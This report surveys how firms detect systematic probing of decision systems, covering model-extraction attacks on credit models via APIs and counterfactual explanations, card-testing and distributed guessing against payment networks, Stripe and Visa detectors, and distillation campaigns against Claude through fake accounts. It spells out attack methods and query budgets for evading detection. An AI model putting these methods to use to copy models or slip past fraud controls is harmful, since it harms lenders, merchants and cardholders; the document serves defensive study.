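Unrelated accounts give a ratio of about 1. If each program is busy for a share *p* of the time and picks one of *M* accounts at random, the ratio is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*). With 40 accounts and programs that are busy 80% of the time, the ratio is about 0.2.

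Comparing timing helps most once a firm already knows some of the group's accounts. Starting from 20% of a group, Khilar ranked all the other accounts on the service by how well their timing fitted with the known ones. After 20 minutes of traffic, an account from the group ranked above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several common ways of splitting the work. For some other ways, the figure was 64% to 81%. The method finds nothing if each program uses only its own account, because the accounts then behave exactly like those of unrelated customers running automated jobs.

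The tests included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the method linked those accounts almost perfectly. Khilar writes that timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

The firm can also use timing to run a much less disruptive version of the random experiment. It delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds and checks whether the next requests from other accounts also arrive later. This delayed answers by an average of 76 milliseconds, which few people would notice.

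These methods may work less well in finance. A language model takes several seconds to write an answer, so requests from different accounts overlap and form a pattern. An insurer's pricing model may return a result in a fraction of a second, which leaves little overlap to measure.

### From chat logs to transactions

No published study appears to have tested any of these cross-account detectors on loan applications, insurance quotes or payments. A lender could in principle adapt them, because MMD works with any measure of similarity, but it would have to decide how to compare applications and which accounts to include. Khilar's main tests left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week. A loan applicant may send only one, so a monitor with that cutoff would exclude a prober who sent one application from each of 21 accounts.

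Financial firms compare accounts to find fraud. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) describes a system that groups accounts on an online payment platform by the details they share. Many fraud rings avoid reusing phone numbers, payment cards and bank accounts, so a system that relied only on these links would miss much of the fraud. The platform has used the system to find rings it had not known about.

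*FRAUDGUESS* (2025) looks for groups of cards whose payments are similar in timing and amount. One pattern it found consisted mostly of $0.99 payments and was concentrated at a single merchant, where the financial institution knew of no earlier fraud. Someone testing a firm's fraud rules would also make many small, regular payments, but a pattern like this doesn't reveal the motive.

Slow confirmation of fraud also limits these systems. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a way for banks to share scrambled device identifiers and the number of fraudulent payments from each device. Once one bank confirms a fraud ring, the others can recognise its devices. But most of a ring's activity happens before any bank has confirmed it, so the paper concludes that faster confirmation matters more than a better identifier.

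Probing is even harder to confirm because there is usually no victim to report it. A cardholder may notice a payment they didn't make, but a competitor can copy a pricing model without causing a charge that anyone would notice. Without confirmed cases, a firm can't easily tell how well its detector works.

In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) illustrated this with a simulated chatbot service, because no public collection of labelled attacks on language models existed. Lee assumed that the provider would eventually identify only 10% of the sessions in which someone was copying the model, typically after about 90 days. Lee trained a detector to recognise several kinds of misuse and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the true labels, which only the simulation's designer could know, but 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that a real provider would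 have.

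## Tests on credit and fraud models, and how realistic they are

Researchers have tested most detectors on pictures or chats. Financial data appears more often in studies of the attacks. In these studies, researchers train a credit model on public records, use its answers to build a copy, and count the queries needed. The counts suggest that a detector might have few queries to analyze, but the models in these experiments answer more freely than most lenders do.

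### Copying a credit model from its answers

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants. They put the tree on BigML, a cloud service that let customers charge others for using their models, and copied it with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested. At BigML's minimum rate, the queries would have cost between 12 cents and $5.75, depending on the subscription.

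The questions in a decision tree lead each applicant to an end point, called a leaf. With each answer, BigML returned a confidence value based on the training records that had reached the same leaf, so the value roughly identified the leaf. By changing the inputs and watching this value, Tramèr and colleagues could tell when an applicant had moved to a different leaf. When confidence values were withheld, they needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy several other types of model, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

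The researchers trained the target model themselves, in their own account, so the test doesn't show whether a lender would have noticed the attack. The attack also took more queries than there were people in the data set. Anyone who had the 1,000 records could have trained a similar tree without sending any queries.

### What explanations add

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what change would have led to approval. This gives someone probing the model a second applicant profile with a known result, right next to the decision boundary.

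Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, measured how much this helps, using records of 29,986 credit card users in Taiwan. They copied a small neural network that used 23 facts about a customer to predict whether they would default. Each query returned a prediction and one counterfactual, and the copy was trained on both. The table shows how often the copy and the original made the same prediction for customers whose records neither was trained on.

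| Queries | Counterfactuals | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One per query | 97.1% |
| 250 | One per query | 97.9% |
| 500 | One per query | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | One per query | 98.6% |
| 4,948 | None | 88.5% |

These figures are for a prober who knew the design of the network, but not knowing it made almost no difference.

The benefit of explanations is probably smaller than the last row suggests. About 78% of the people in this data set did not default, and the copy made without explanations was right 77.9% of the time. A model that predicted "no default" for everyone would do about as well. If the copy learned to do that, the 88.5% is the share of customers for whom the original also predicted "no default".

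Counterfactuals prevent this failure because each one has the opposite result from the query it explains, so half of the copy's training examples are defaults. A prober without explanations could get some of the same benefit by sending a more balanced set of applications.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. They argue that a fair comparison should change only the explanation:

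Δ = *M*(*o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*o*, *K*, *Q*).

Here *M* is a measure of success such as agreement, *o* is the model's predictions, *e* is its explanations, *K* is what the prober already knows and *Q* is the number of queries. Many studies also change the search method or the data, so their results mix several effects. "One query" can also mean different things, because a system may run its model many times to produce a single explanation.

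The prober in the Taiwanese experiment also had real customer records to send. Aïvodji and colleagues tested probers with and without real records, using US census data and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 1,000 queries with counterfactuals, agreement was 94% to 95% for a prober with real records, about 93% for one who invented people knowing only how common each value was, and 84% to 86% for one who filled in the fields at random. A prober who knows roughly what applicants look like therefore loses little by inventing them, if the lender accepts invented applicants.

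In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) sent each counterfactual back to the model and asked for a counterfactual of it. The two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, at about the same distance from it, so a copy trained on such pairs tends to put its boundary between them. A copy trained on only the original application and one counterfactual can put its boundary too close to the application, which may be far from the real boundary.

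Researchers tested a method for copying models by querying them. They used data on about 20,000 borrowers from Give Me Some Credit, a public data set, and about 10,500 people with credit lines secured on their homes. Across 100 runs with few queries, the copies agreed with the original models more often than copies made by earlier methods did. The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

A prober can use this method only if the lender tells approved applicants what would have got them refused. Wang, Qian and Miao acknowledge that this is uncommon. A lender could block the method by explaining only its refusals, which are the decisions most customers want explained.

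### Perfect copies of decision trees

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal use counterfactuals to copy decision trees exactly in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025). They start with an applicant in the middle of the range of every input and ask for the smallest change that would reverse the result. The answer reveals one of the tree's cut points, such as an income of £41,500. They divide the range there and repeat the process in each part. When no change within a part would reverse the result, everyone in that part must get the same decision.

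If input *i* has *sᵢ* cut points, their limit on the number of queries simplifies to

2(*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)…(*sₘ* + 1) − 1,

where *m* is the number of inputs. A tree with two inputs and four cut points on each would take at most 49 queries. With 20 such inputs the limit is about 190 trillion, so the guarantee of a perfect copy is worth little for a large model in the worst case.

Copying actual models took far fewer queries. Khouna and colleagues made exact copies of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, with 74 to 148 queries on average. Those forests predicted whether offenders would be arrested again from only five inputs, so a credit model could take many more queries. The researchers also copied single trees trained on German Credit and the Taiwanese card data. Their method usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the one Tramèr and colleagues used on BigML.

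The attack requires the exact smallest change that would reverse a decision, and the attacker must be able to limit each explanation to a chosen range. An ordinary refusal letter would not support this. A bank's online tool that let customers hold some details constant and adjust others would come closer.

### Explanations that lenders might give

When US lenders refuse credit, they must give the principal reasons. These resemble a feature-importance explanation, which ranks the inputs by how much they affected the result. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack that Oksuz and colleagues include in their review, uses such rankings to decide which input to change next. It used 100 queries to make a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer. Complex decision trees required more examples, and more varied ones. AUTOLYCUS used the explanation's numerical weights, so a list of reasons without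 numbers would give a prober less information.

A lender that offers counterfactuals could make them less precise. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which Ezzeddine and co-authors added privacy noise when generating the explanations. Agreement between the copied models and the original fell towards the level a prober would reach without explanations, while the advice remained somewhat useful to applicants. A lender could also add a safety margin, so that applicants who follow the advice are approved even if their details vary slightly, but this gives weaker protection. For linear models, Otto and colleagues showed how to recover the exact boundary even from explanations with such a margin, provided the lender generates them by an exact rule.

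Explanations can also reveal who was in a model's training data. Pawelczyk and co-authors (2023) tried to infer this from how large a change the explanation suggested for each person. In the best case that Oksuz and colleagues cite, on the home credit data, the attack identified 5.1% of the people in the training data while wrongly naming 1% of the others. In several tests on other data, the results were close to chance. The attack takes only one query per person, so there is no series of similar applications for a detector to find.

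Someone who obtains the explanation of another customer's result may be able to reconstruct that customer's details. Toma and Kikuchi proved that this can be done without error for a linear model if the explanation states exactly how much each input contributed to the result. The prober calibrates the method with ordinary queries about their own details, though in some cases no queries are needed. The lender's query logs might therefore show nothing unusual, so it would have to prevent the attack by protecting the explanation reports it stores and sends.

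### Why fraud models are harder to probe

Researchers have also got simulated fraud past bank fraud models. A review, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), found only a few such studies. One used a set of German loan records that was much smaller than most banks' transaction data and had a higher share of the cases to be detected. The review, co-written by an employee of the payments company Worldline, argues that these tests mostly leave out several obstacles a prober would face in a real payment system.

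Every attempt to probe a card fraud model requires a card. A stolen or cloned card costs money, and the bank may block it before the prober has learned much. Automatic checks also limit how quickly anyone can make payments with the same card. A prober might therefore get only a few answers from each card, compared with the thousands they could get from an image classifier.

Fraud models also judge a payment partly by the card's history. Suppose a fraudster uses the halving search described earlier to find the largest payment a bank will approve. Each test payment becomes part of the history, so the limit may have changed by the third attempt. Another card has a different history and perhaps a different limit. The customer can't see some inputs, such as the number of recent frauds at a shop's payment terminal.

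A bank may approve a payment it finds suspicious, then send it to an investigator and block the card later, so the fraudster can't tell from the approval whether the payment looked genuine. Banks also update their models as customers' habits change, which can make the answers a fraudster got earlier out of date.

A fraudster with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid much of this by using each card once and finishing before the model changed. Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards would make the threat realistic. This matters because making a model harder to evade usually makes it less accurate, so a bank that overestimated the threat would refuse more legitimate payments or miss more ordinary fraud.

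The credit experiments also leave out most of these obstacles. Their models responded immediately, stayed the same throughout and processed any application submitted. A real lender's model may also use credit records that the applicant can't edit, so a prober would probably need more queries in practice than the experiments did.

### Orders just under the threshold

Some merchants suspect that fraudsters have already worked out their scoring systems. In Frank on Fraud's *Uh Oh. Fraudsters Find Ways To Exploit Your Fraud Scores*, the podcaster Karisse Hendrick says that merchants are seeing more chargebacks (payments the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them) on orders that scored one or two points below their cutoff for declining an order. Hendrick gives no figures, so this evidence is anecdotal.

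Chargebacks could also be concentrated just under the threshold without any probing. If a fraud score works, the share of fraudulent orders rises with the score. The merchant declines everything above the threshold, so among approved orders that share should be highest just under it. An increase in these chargebacks might mean only that there is more fraud, or that the score has become less accurate.

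A merchant could get better evidence by counting all orders at each score, including the declined ones. Customers who don't know the threshold have no reason to stay below it, so the number of orders should change smoothly from one score to the next. A pile-up just below the threshold, with a gap just above it, would suggest that some customers know where it is.

### How many queries outsiders can send

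In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI how much access outsiders have to their systems. They compared the answers with the number of queries used in 40 papers on model extraction.

| Queries an outsider can send | Respondents | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
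| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the papers assumed that outsiders could make between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of respondents reported allowing a number in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. The 250 queries that produced a 98% copy of the Taiwanese credit model would be possible on between 24% and 29% of the respondents' systems.

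Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between the number of queries a company allowed and the number of inputs its model had. This suggests that companies did not base their query limits on how easy their models were to copy, although the number of inputs is only a rough guide to that.

The survey is weak evidence about banks and insurers. Only 4.8% of the respondents, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance. The survey also counted both employees and clients as insiders, and defined outsiders as third parties or the general public, so a bank that answered "none" for outsiders might still let millions of customers query its model. The researchers recruited respondents partly through personal contacts and social media. They collected the answers between April and July 2023, so practice may have changed since.

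### Detectors and financial data

None of the four extraction studies ran a detector alongside its attack. Aïvodji and colleagues argue, without testing it, that their method would be hard to detect through monitoring, because a prober can choose all the queries in advance, needs only a few hundred and can divide them among several accounts. According to Oksuz and colleagues, there is "partial or indirect" evidence that query limits and detectors such as PRADA stop attacks based on explanations.

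The error rates given earlier for per-account and cross-account detectors were measured on images and text, not on loan applications, insurance quotes or payments. Some of the systems that compare accounts or cards have run on real payment data, but they are meant to detect fraud, not probing. The detectors designed for decision trees suit a lender's data best in principle, but their false-alarm rates on honest applicants are unclear.

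In the Taiwanese credit experiment, the prober queried the model with a random sample of real customers' records. If a lender's ordinary applications came from the same population, a detector that looked only at the contents of queries would flag the prober no more often than an honest user who sent the same number. The lender could notice that one account had submitted applications for 250 different people, but a broker's account would look the same.

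Other methods should be easier to recognise. Applications filled in at random would include many implausible people, and the search for a tree's cut points begins with an applicant exactly in the middle of the range on every input. A prober using the method in *DualCF* sends the lender's suggestions back unchanged, probably within seconds. An honest applicant may also return with the suggested changes, but usually only once, and after taking time to save more or pay off a debt.

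A lender could check these predictions by planting simulated attacks in its records of past applications, much as Khilar did with chat logs. It could then measure error rates for its own customers, including its brokers, without exposing a live model.

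## Card payments, where probing is detected at scale

Payment companies can study real systematic queries instead of simulating them, because criminals have been sending them for years. An online card payment is a query to a decision system. The merchant sends the card details and an amount, and the system approves or declines the payment. In enumeration, also called card testing, someone sends many of these queries to find out which card details are valid. According to Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025), enumeration led to about $1.1 billion of further fraud in one year.

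Card testers want valid card data rather than a copy of a model, which makes them easier to catch than someone probing a credit model. Most guesses at a card's details are wrong, so testing produces a burst of declined payments. By contrast, the six-application search for an income cutoff described earlier produced three approvals and three refusals, which would not stand out. Victims of card testing can also report it.

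Telling a planned series of queries from heavy honest use is much the same problem for card payments and financial AI models, and so is detecting a series that someone has split between many places.

### Guessing across 389 payment sites

In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) studied the payment pages of 389 of the most visited websites and recorded how many attempts each site allowed a customer who entered wrong card details.

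| Attempts allowed | Sites |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 27 |
| 6 to 10 | 276 |
| 11 to 50 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 6 |
| Site used 3D Secure | 47 |

With 3D Secure, the bank that issued the card checks the customer's identity before it approves the payment, so it can see every attempt on the card from any site.

Most of the other sites had a sensible limit on attempts. The researchers, most of them at Newcastle University, tested whether these limits still worked when someone spread the attempts on one card over many sites. They used only their own cards, including seven Visa cards. Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when the attempts came from several sites. Visa's network did not stop the guessing. The researchers made more than 11,000 attempts at the cards' security codes without meeting a central limit, and found the right details for every Visa card.

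The site limits failed because each site counted only its own attempts. If 300 sites each allow ten attempts, one card can receive 3,000. A network that counts a card's attempts across all sites can block any further attempts after ten.

Few of the companies involved in a payment can count all the guesses made about a card across different sites. A merchant sees only the attempts on its own site. A payment gateway, which passes merchants' requests to the card network, sees the attempts at all the merchants it serves, but not those sent through other gateways. Ali and colleagues write that even the issuing bank would not see every guess unless the site used 3D Secure. They conclude that either all merchants should check the same card details, which would make guessing far slower, or a gateway or network should monitor every attempt.

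Visa replied that the study did not account for its other fraud prevention systems, according to Threatpost's *Distributed Guessing Attack Reels in Payment Card Data*. Ali answered that the work showed how an advanced attacker could get past those layers. The researchers had some evidence for this, because they had used guessed card details to send money abroad, and the recipient collected it. But one transfer can't show how often Visa's other systems would have stopped a criminal. Some reports linked the method to thefts from Tesco Bank customers in Britain, but Ali told Threatpost there was not enough evidence for that.

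Seven cards are enough to show that a limit was missing. The experiment says little about how many criminals had noticed.

### What the sites did about it

The researchers told Visa and 36 of the largest affected sites what they had found. Four weeks later, eight of the 36 sites had changed their settings.

Two of the eight began asking for the customer's address. Ali and colleagues thought this was a poor choice because it gave guessers one more detail to test and could weaken the payment system as a whole. Two others made customers wait longer after several wrong attempts. One site that had allowed unlimited attempts set a limit of 100 per card per day. Another cut its daily limit per internet address from 50 to 10. The last two added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle to stop automated programs, and later replaced it with a limit of five attempts per internet address per day.

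Ali and colleagues did not find out why the other sites didn't change their settings. One possible reason is that a stricter site pays the whole cost of its checks but gets little of the benefit. The site that cut its limit from 50 to ten removed only 40 of thousands of possible attempts, so cardholders were hardly any safer. Stricter checks can also drive away customers. Ali and colleagues cite 2014 figures in which up to 43% of US customers and 55% of Chinese customers abandoned a purchase at the 3D Secure login screen.

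Insurers that sell through several comparison sites face a similar difficulty, and they also lack a common identifier like the card number. Mastercard could count wrong attempts on one card because they all used the same number, but someone probing an insurer can invent a different driver for each quote request.

### Velocity checks in practice

A velocity check counts recent attempts, like the rate limits described earlier. The hard part is choosing what to count. A limit on attempts per card stops someone who makes many guesses about one card, but not someone who tries each of 10,000 stolen cards once. To catch the second person, a merchant has to count attempts by something they have in common, such as the device, internet address or customer account.

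Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide for merchants, suggests limiting how many cards can be added to an account and how many new customers can come from one internet address in a day. It warns that a filter based on a single feature, such as the address, is usually not enough, and recommends combining several measures. For example, a merchant could let the first payment from an address through unchecked, then require a CAPTCHA for further attempts over the next few hours.

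That rule is mild for most customers, who pay once and leave. But if 40 people in an office share an internet address and all order lunch from the same website, 39 of them will have to complete a CAPTCHA. They can still pay after completing it, whereas a fixed limit would block any payments over the limit.

Merchants can look like card testers when they retry failed payments. Suppose a subscription service charges 10,000 customers on the first of the month and 800 payments fail. If it retries all 800 at once and 10% succeed, it produces 720 declined payments within minutes. Stripe warns that large bursts of retries with a low success rate can resemble card testing, and that banks may become stricter with the merchant in response. Spreading the retries over several days would look less suspicious, and would probably give more customers time to put money in their accounts.

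Missing an attack also harms honest customers. When testers use a merchant's site, they give the merchant a high decline rate, which makes all its payments look riskier to banks. Stripe notes that banks may keep declining more of the merchant's legitimate payments after the testing stops. Successful tests can also look like sales to new customers, which makes the merchant's records less accurate.

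Testers have adapted to velocity checks. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes attacks spread over merchants around the world, with too few attempts at each to exceed the usual limits. Ten extra payments at each of 5,000 merchants would not attract any merchant's attention, but they would add up to 50,000 attempts. Visa responds by looking for patterns across its whole network.

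### What Visa sees and reports

Visa uses an AI system called Visa Account Attack Intelligence to identify enumeration. When the system finds an attack, Visa can notify the merchant and the merchant's bank, and help them block the worst attacks. Visa says it first conducts an "extensive impact review" to minimize the effect on legitimate activity. This is a useful precaution, because a block across the network could stop honest customers at many merchants at once. Visa has not said how much legitimate activity it is prepared to disrupt, so outsiders can't judge how cautious the review is.

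Visa publishes a threats report twice a year. The table lists the enumeration figures from its spring 2025 report, Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), and the latest report, which Visa (2026) announced in November.

| Period | Attacks | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 22% more suspected attack transactions than in the previous six months | About $1.1 billion in a one-year period |
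| July to December 2025 | 13% more unique attacks blocked | Down 16% on the same period of 2024 |
| January to June 2026 | Volume up 35% on a year earlier; 200% more transactions blocked than in the previous six months | Down 21.4% on a year earlier |

The figures for blocked attacks are hard to interpret on their own, because Visa would block more if its detectors improved or if criminals attacked more often. The count of unique attacks also doesn't show their size, since one attack might contain a hundred transactions and another a million.

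Falling losses are better evidence. In the first half of 2026, losses fell by 21.4% while the volume of enumeration rose by 35%, so losses per unit of enumeration fell by about 42%. This is hard to attribute to criminals losing interest in enumeration, although Visa reports that many have turned to scams, in which they persuade people to make payments themselves.

The loss figures may still make the defences look more effective than they are, because criminals often wait before using the cards they have tested. Visa analysed card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. Some losses from the attacks of early 2026 may therefore not appear until 2027. The delay also means that a network that recognises the testing when it happens can warn the bank long before anyone misuses the card.

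In the 2024 figures, attack transactions rose by 22% but the number of cards involved rose by only 8%, so testers were making about 13% more attempts per card.

In the latest report, Visa found that attackers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to test payment controls as well as cards, which is closer to probing a model. The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), a Ghanaian newspaper's account of the report, describes agents that can test fraud controls continuously and change tactics as the defences respond. Their users want to learn what the fraud system lets through, which is the threshold-seeking described at the start. Visa has published no separate figures for this activity, and its enumeration figures can't be used as a substitute.

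### Stripe's detector

A card network sees payments at every merchant that accepts its cards, but only those made with its own cards. A payment processor such as Stripe sees all brands of card, but only at the merchants it serves. Stripe also receives details of the checkout, such as the device the customer used.

Stripe at first relied heavily on limits and on models built for particular kinds of fraud. During an earlier wave of card testing, it added dozens of rate limiters, which blocked nearly 40 million test transactions in less than a year. The limiters and better models together halved the number of attacks that got through. Stripe says that by spring 2025 it had reduced card testing by 80% over two years.

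In 2025 Stripe introduced a detector that works in two stages. The first is its Payments Foundation Model, which was trained on tens of billions of transactions and turns each payment into an embedding, much as the encoders described earlier do for text. The model uses a lot of context, including recent activity by the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for a podcast interview with Stripe's Emily Sands.

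The second stage processes the embeddings of a series of payments in order and predicts whether that traffic is under attack. A single declined $1 payment from a new customer is weak evidence of an attack, but a run of them might reveal one if the payments resemble one another in ways that ordinary customers' payments don't, even when each comes from a different card and address. The detector can therefore find card testing that would pass every velocity check.

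The MMD test described earlier also evaluates a batch of queries as a whole, but it doesn't take their order into account and works poorly when most of the batch is honest. This is a problem at large merchants. If a shop handles a million payments a day, 1,000 test payments are only 0.1% of its traffic.

Stripe's detection rate for attacks on large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe has also called this a 64% improvement, because 97 is 64% more than 59. The share of attacks it missed fell from 41% to 3%.

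The approach was not certain to work. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack, a technology news site, that payments have structure and order, as language does, but fewer distinct elements and less context. Loan applications and insurance quotes have the same limitations. Stripe's result suggests that a model could learn from the data how similar two applications are, without a lender having to define similarity field by field. But Stripe had tens of billions of examples, and a lender might have a few million.

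The lender would also need examples of probing. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe labels successful card tests and retrains its models using these labels, information about new attacks, analysis of fraud patterns and manual reviews. Lenders and insurers have few confirmed cases of probing to train on.

Even Stripe can measure the 97% only against attacks it knows about. An attack that every detector missed and nobody later recognised would not count as a failure, so the true rate could be lower. The comparison with 59% is probably more reliable than either number alone, provided Stripe used the same set of attacks for both. A rate per attack also doesn't show how many cards the testers had checked before Stripe detected them.

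Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, says its model blocks about 90% of card-testing attacks. The 90% and 97% figures are comparable only if the two companies define an attack in the same way.

### Honest payments that get blocked

Neither Visa nor Stripe appears to have published a false-alarm rate for its card-testing detector. Without one, the 97% is hard to judge.

The nearest published figure covers all of Radar, Stripe's fraud detection system. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that around one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and Radar would block about 999 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

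That may be acceptable for payments. A customer whose card is declined can usually try another one, so the mistake causes a minute's delay or a lost sale. An insurer that closed a broker's account with the same chance of being wrong would do much more damage.

The 0.1% doesn't carry over directly to the new detector, because a detector that judges slices of traffic makes its mistakes in groups. Suppose it wrongly flags one slice in 1,000, and each slice contains 500 payments. On average it would still affect 0.1% of honest payments, but 500 customers of the same shop would be affected at once, perhaps during its biggest sale of the year. American Banker reports that Stripe tries to determine whether a rush of payments comes from card testing or a marketing campaign. Shopping software that buys for many people could produce a similar rush, and Visa is developing a protocol to let such agents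 prove their identity.

Stripe can reduce the harm to legitimate customers by choosing a milder response than blocking. According to its guide for merchants, it selects from a range of measures during an attack, including CAPTCHAs and rate limits, so that these customers notice as little as possible. A customer who solves a CAPTCHA and then pays loses a few seconds, which a false-decline rate would not capture. A full measure of the harm would also count the CAPTCHAs shown to legitimate customers and the people who gave up on them.

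Stripe reported that its improvements during the earlier wave of card testing did not increase how often it misidentified legitimate payments. More recently, it said that fraud models customised for individual businesses were catching at least 15% more fraud with "no increase in false positives". Both statements compare a new system with an old one without giving the actual false positive rate.

Stripe could measure that rate by letting a small random sample of flagged payments through and seeing which ones the cardholders disputed. Cardholders would miss some test payments, so the sample would make the detector look worse than it was. Letting the payments through would also cost Stripe or its merchants some money in fraud.

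## What AI model providers have seen

Companies that sell access to large language models also have to recognise systematic querying on live systems. In 2026 Anthropic and Google both published cases in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities. These cases matter to banks and insurers because many financial assistants run on such models.

### Campaigns against Claude

In February, Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned at the start. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply), Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated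 customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. For growth alone to explain the difference, traffic would have had to stay at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day for about six weeks, so Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

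The September report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. The last column of the table shows exchanges per account per day.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | About 850 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | About 6 in that operation |
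| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | – |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | About 280 in that operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | About 13 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu considerably, but it would not have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot. To slow Moonshot, the cap would have to be below six, and an honest user can easily exceed that in one conversation.

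The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had asked questions for their own purposes, so a detector that analysed their queries would have found no probing. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect exchanges. Anthropic's evidence is that the service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but an ordinary reseller might also specialise in models that its customers can't buy directly.

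On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, summarised it in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of running these campaigns. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory dates the campaigns back to late 2024 and says they ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

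### Replies to the accusations

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba also did not reply in June, when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusation was meant to hold China back.

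China's Ministry of Commerce has also responded, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a statement in which the ministry denies that any Chinese company has distilled US models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second point doesn't address the accusation that the companies lacked permission and used fake accounts.

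In July, before Anthropic published its more detailed report, some independent researchers doubted the Kimi K3 claim because they had seen no evidence for it, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Outsiders still can't check the logs behind Anthropic's report, and the advisory may draw partly on the same companies' data. The two documents also don't fully agree about Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling it. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

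The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent users' sensitive data to Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by 22 September, and the investigation has not yet produced a finding.

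### What gave the campaigns away

Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Khilar says this prompt linked the accounts. Anthropic describes the prompt but doesn't explain how it linked them. A provider that knows the wording of a fixed prompt can easily search for it, but the operator can change the wording just as easily.

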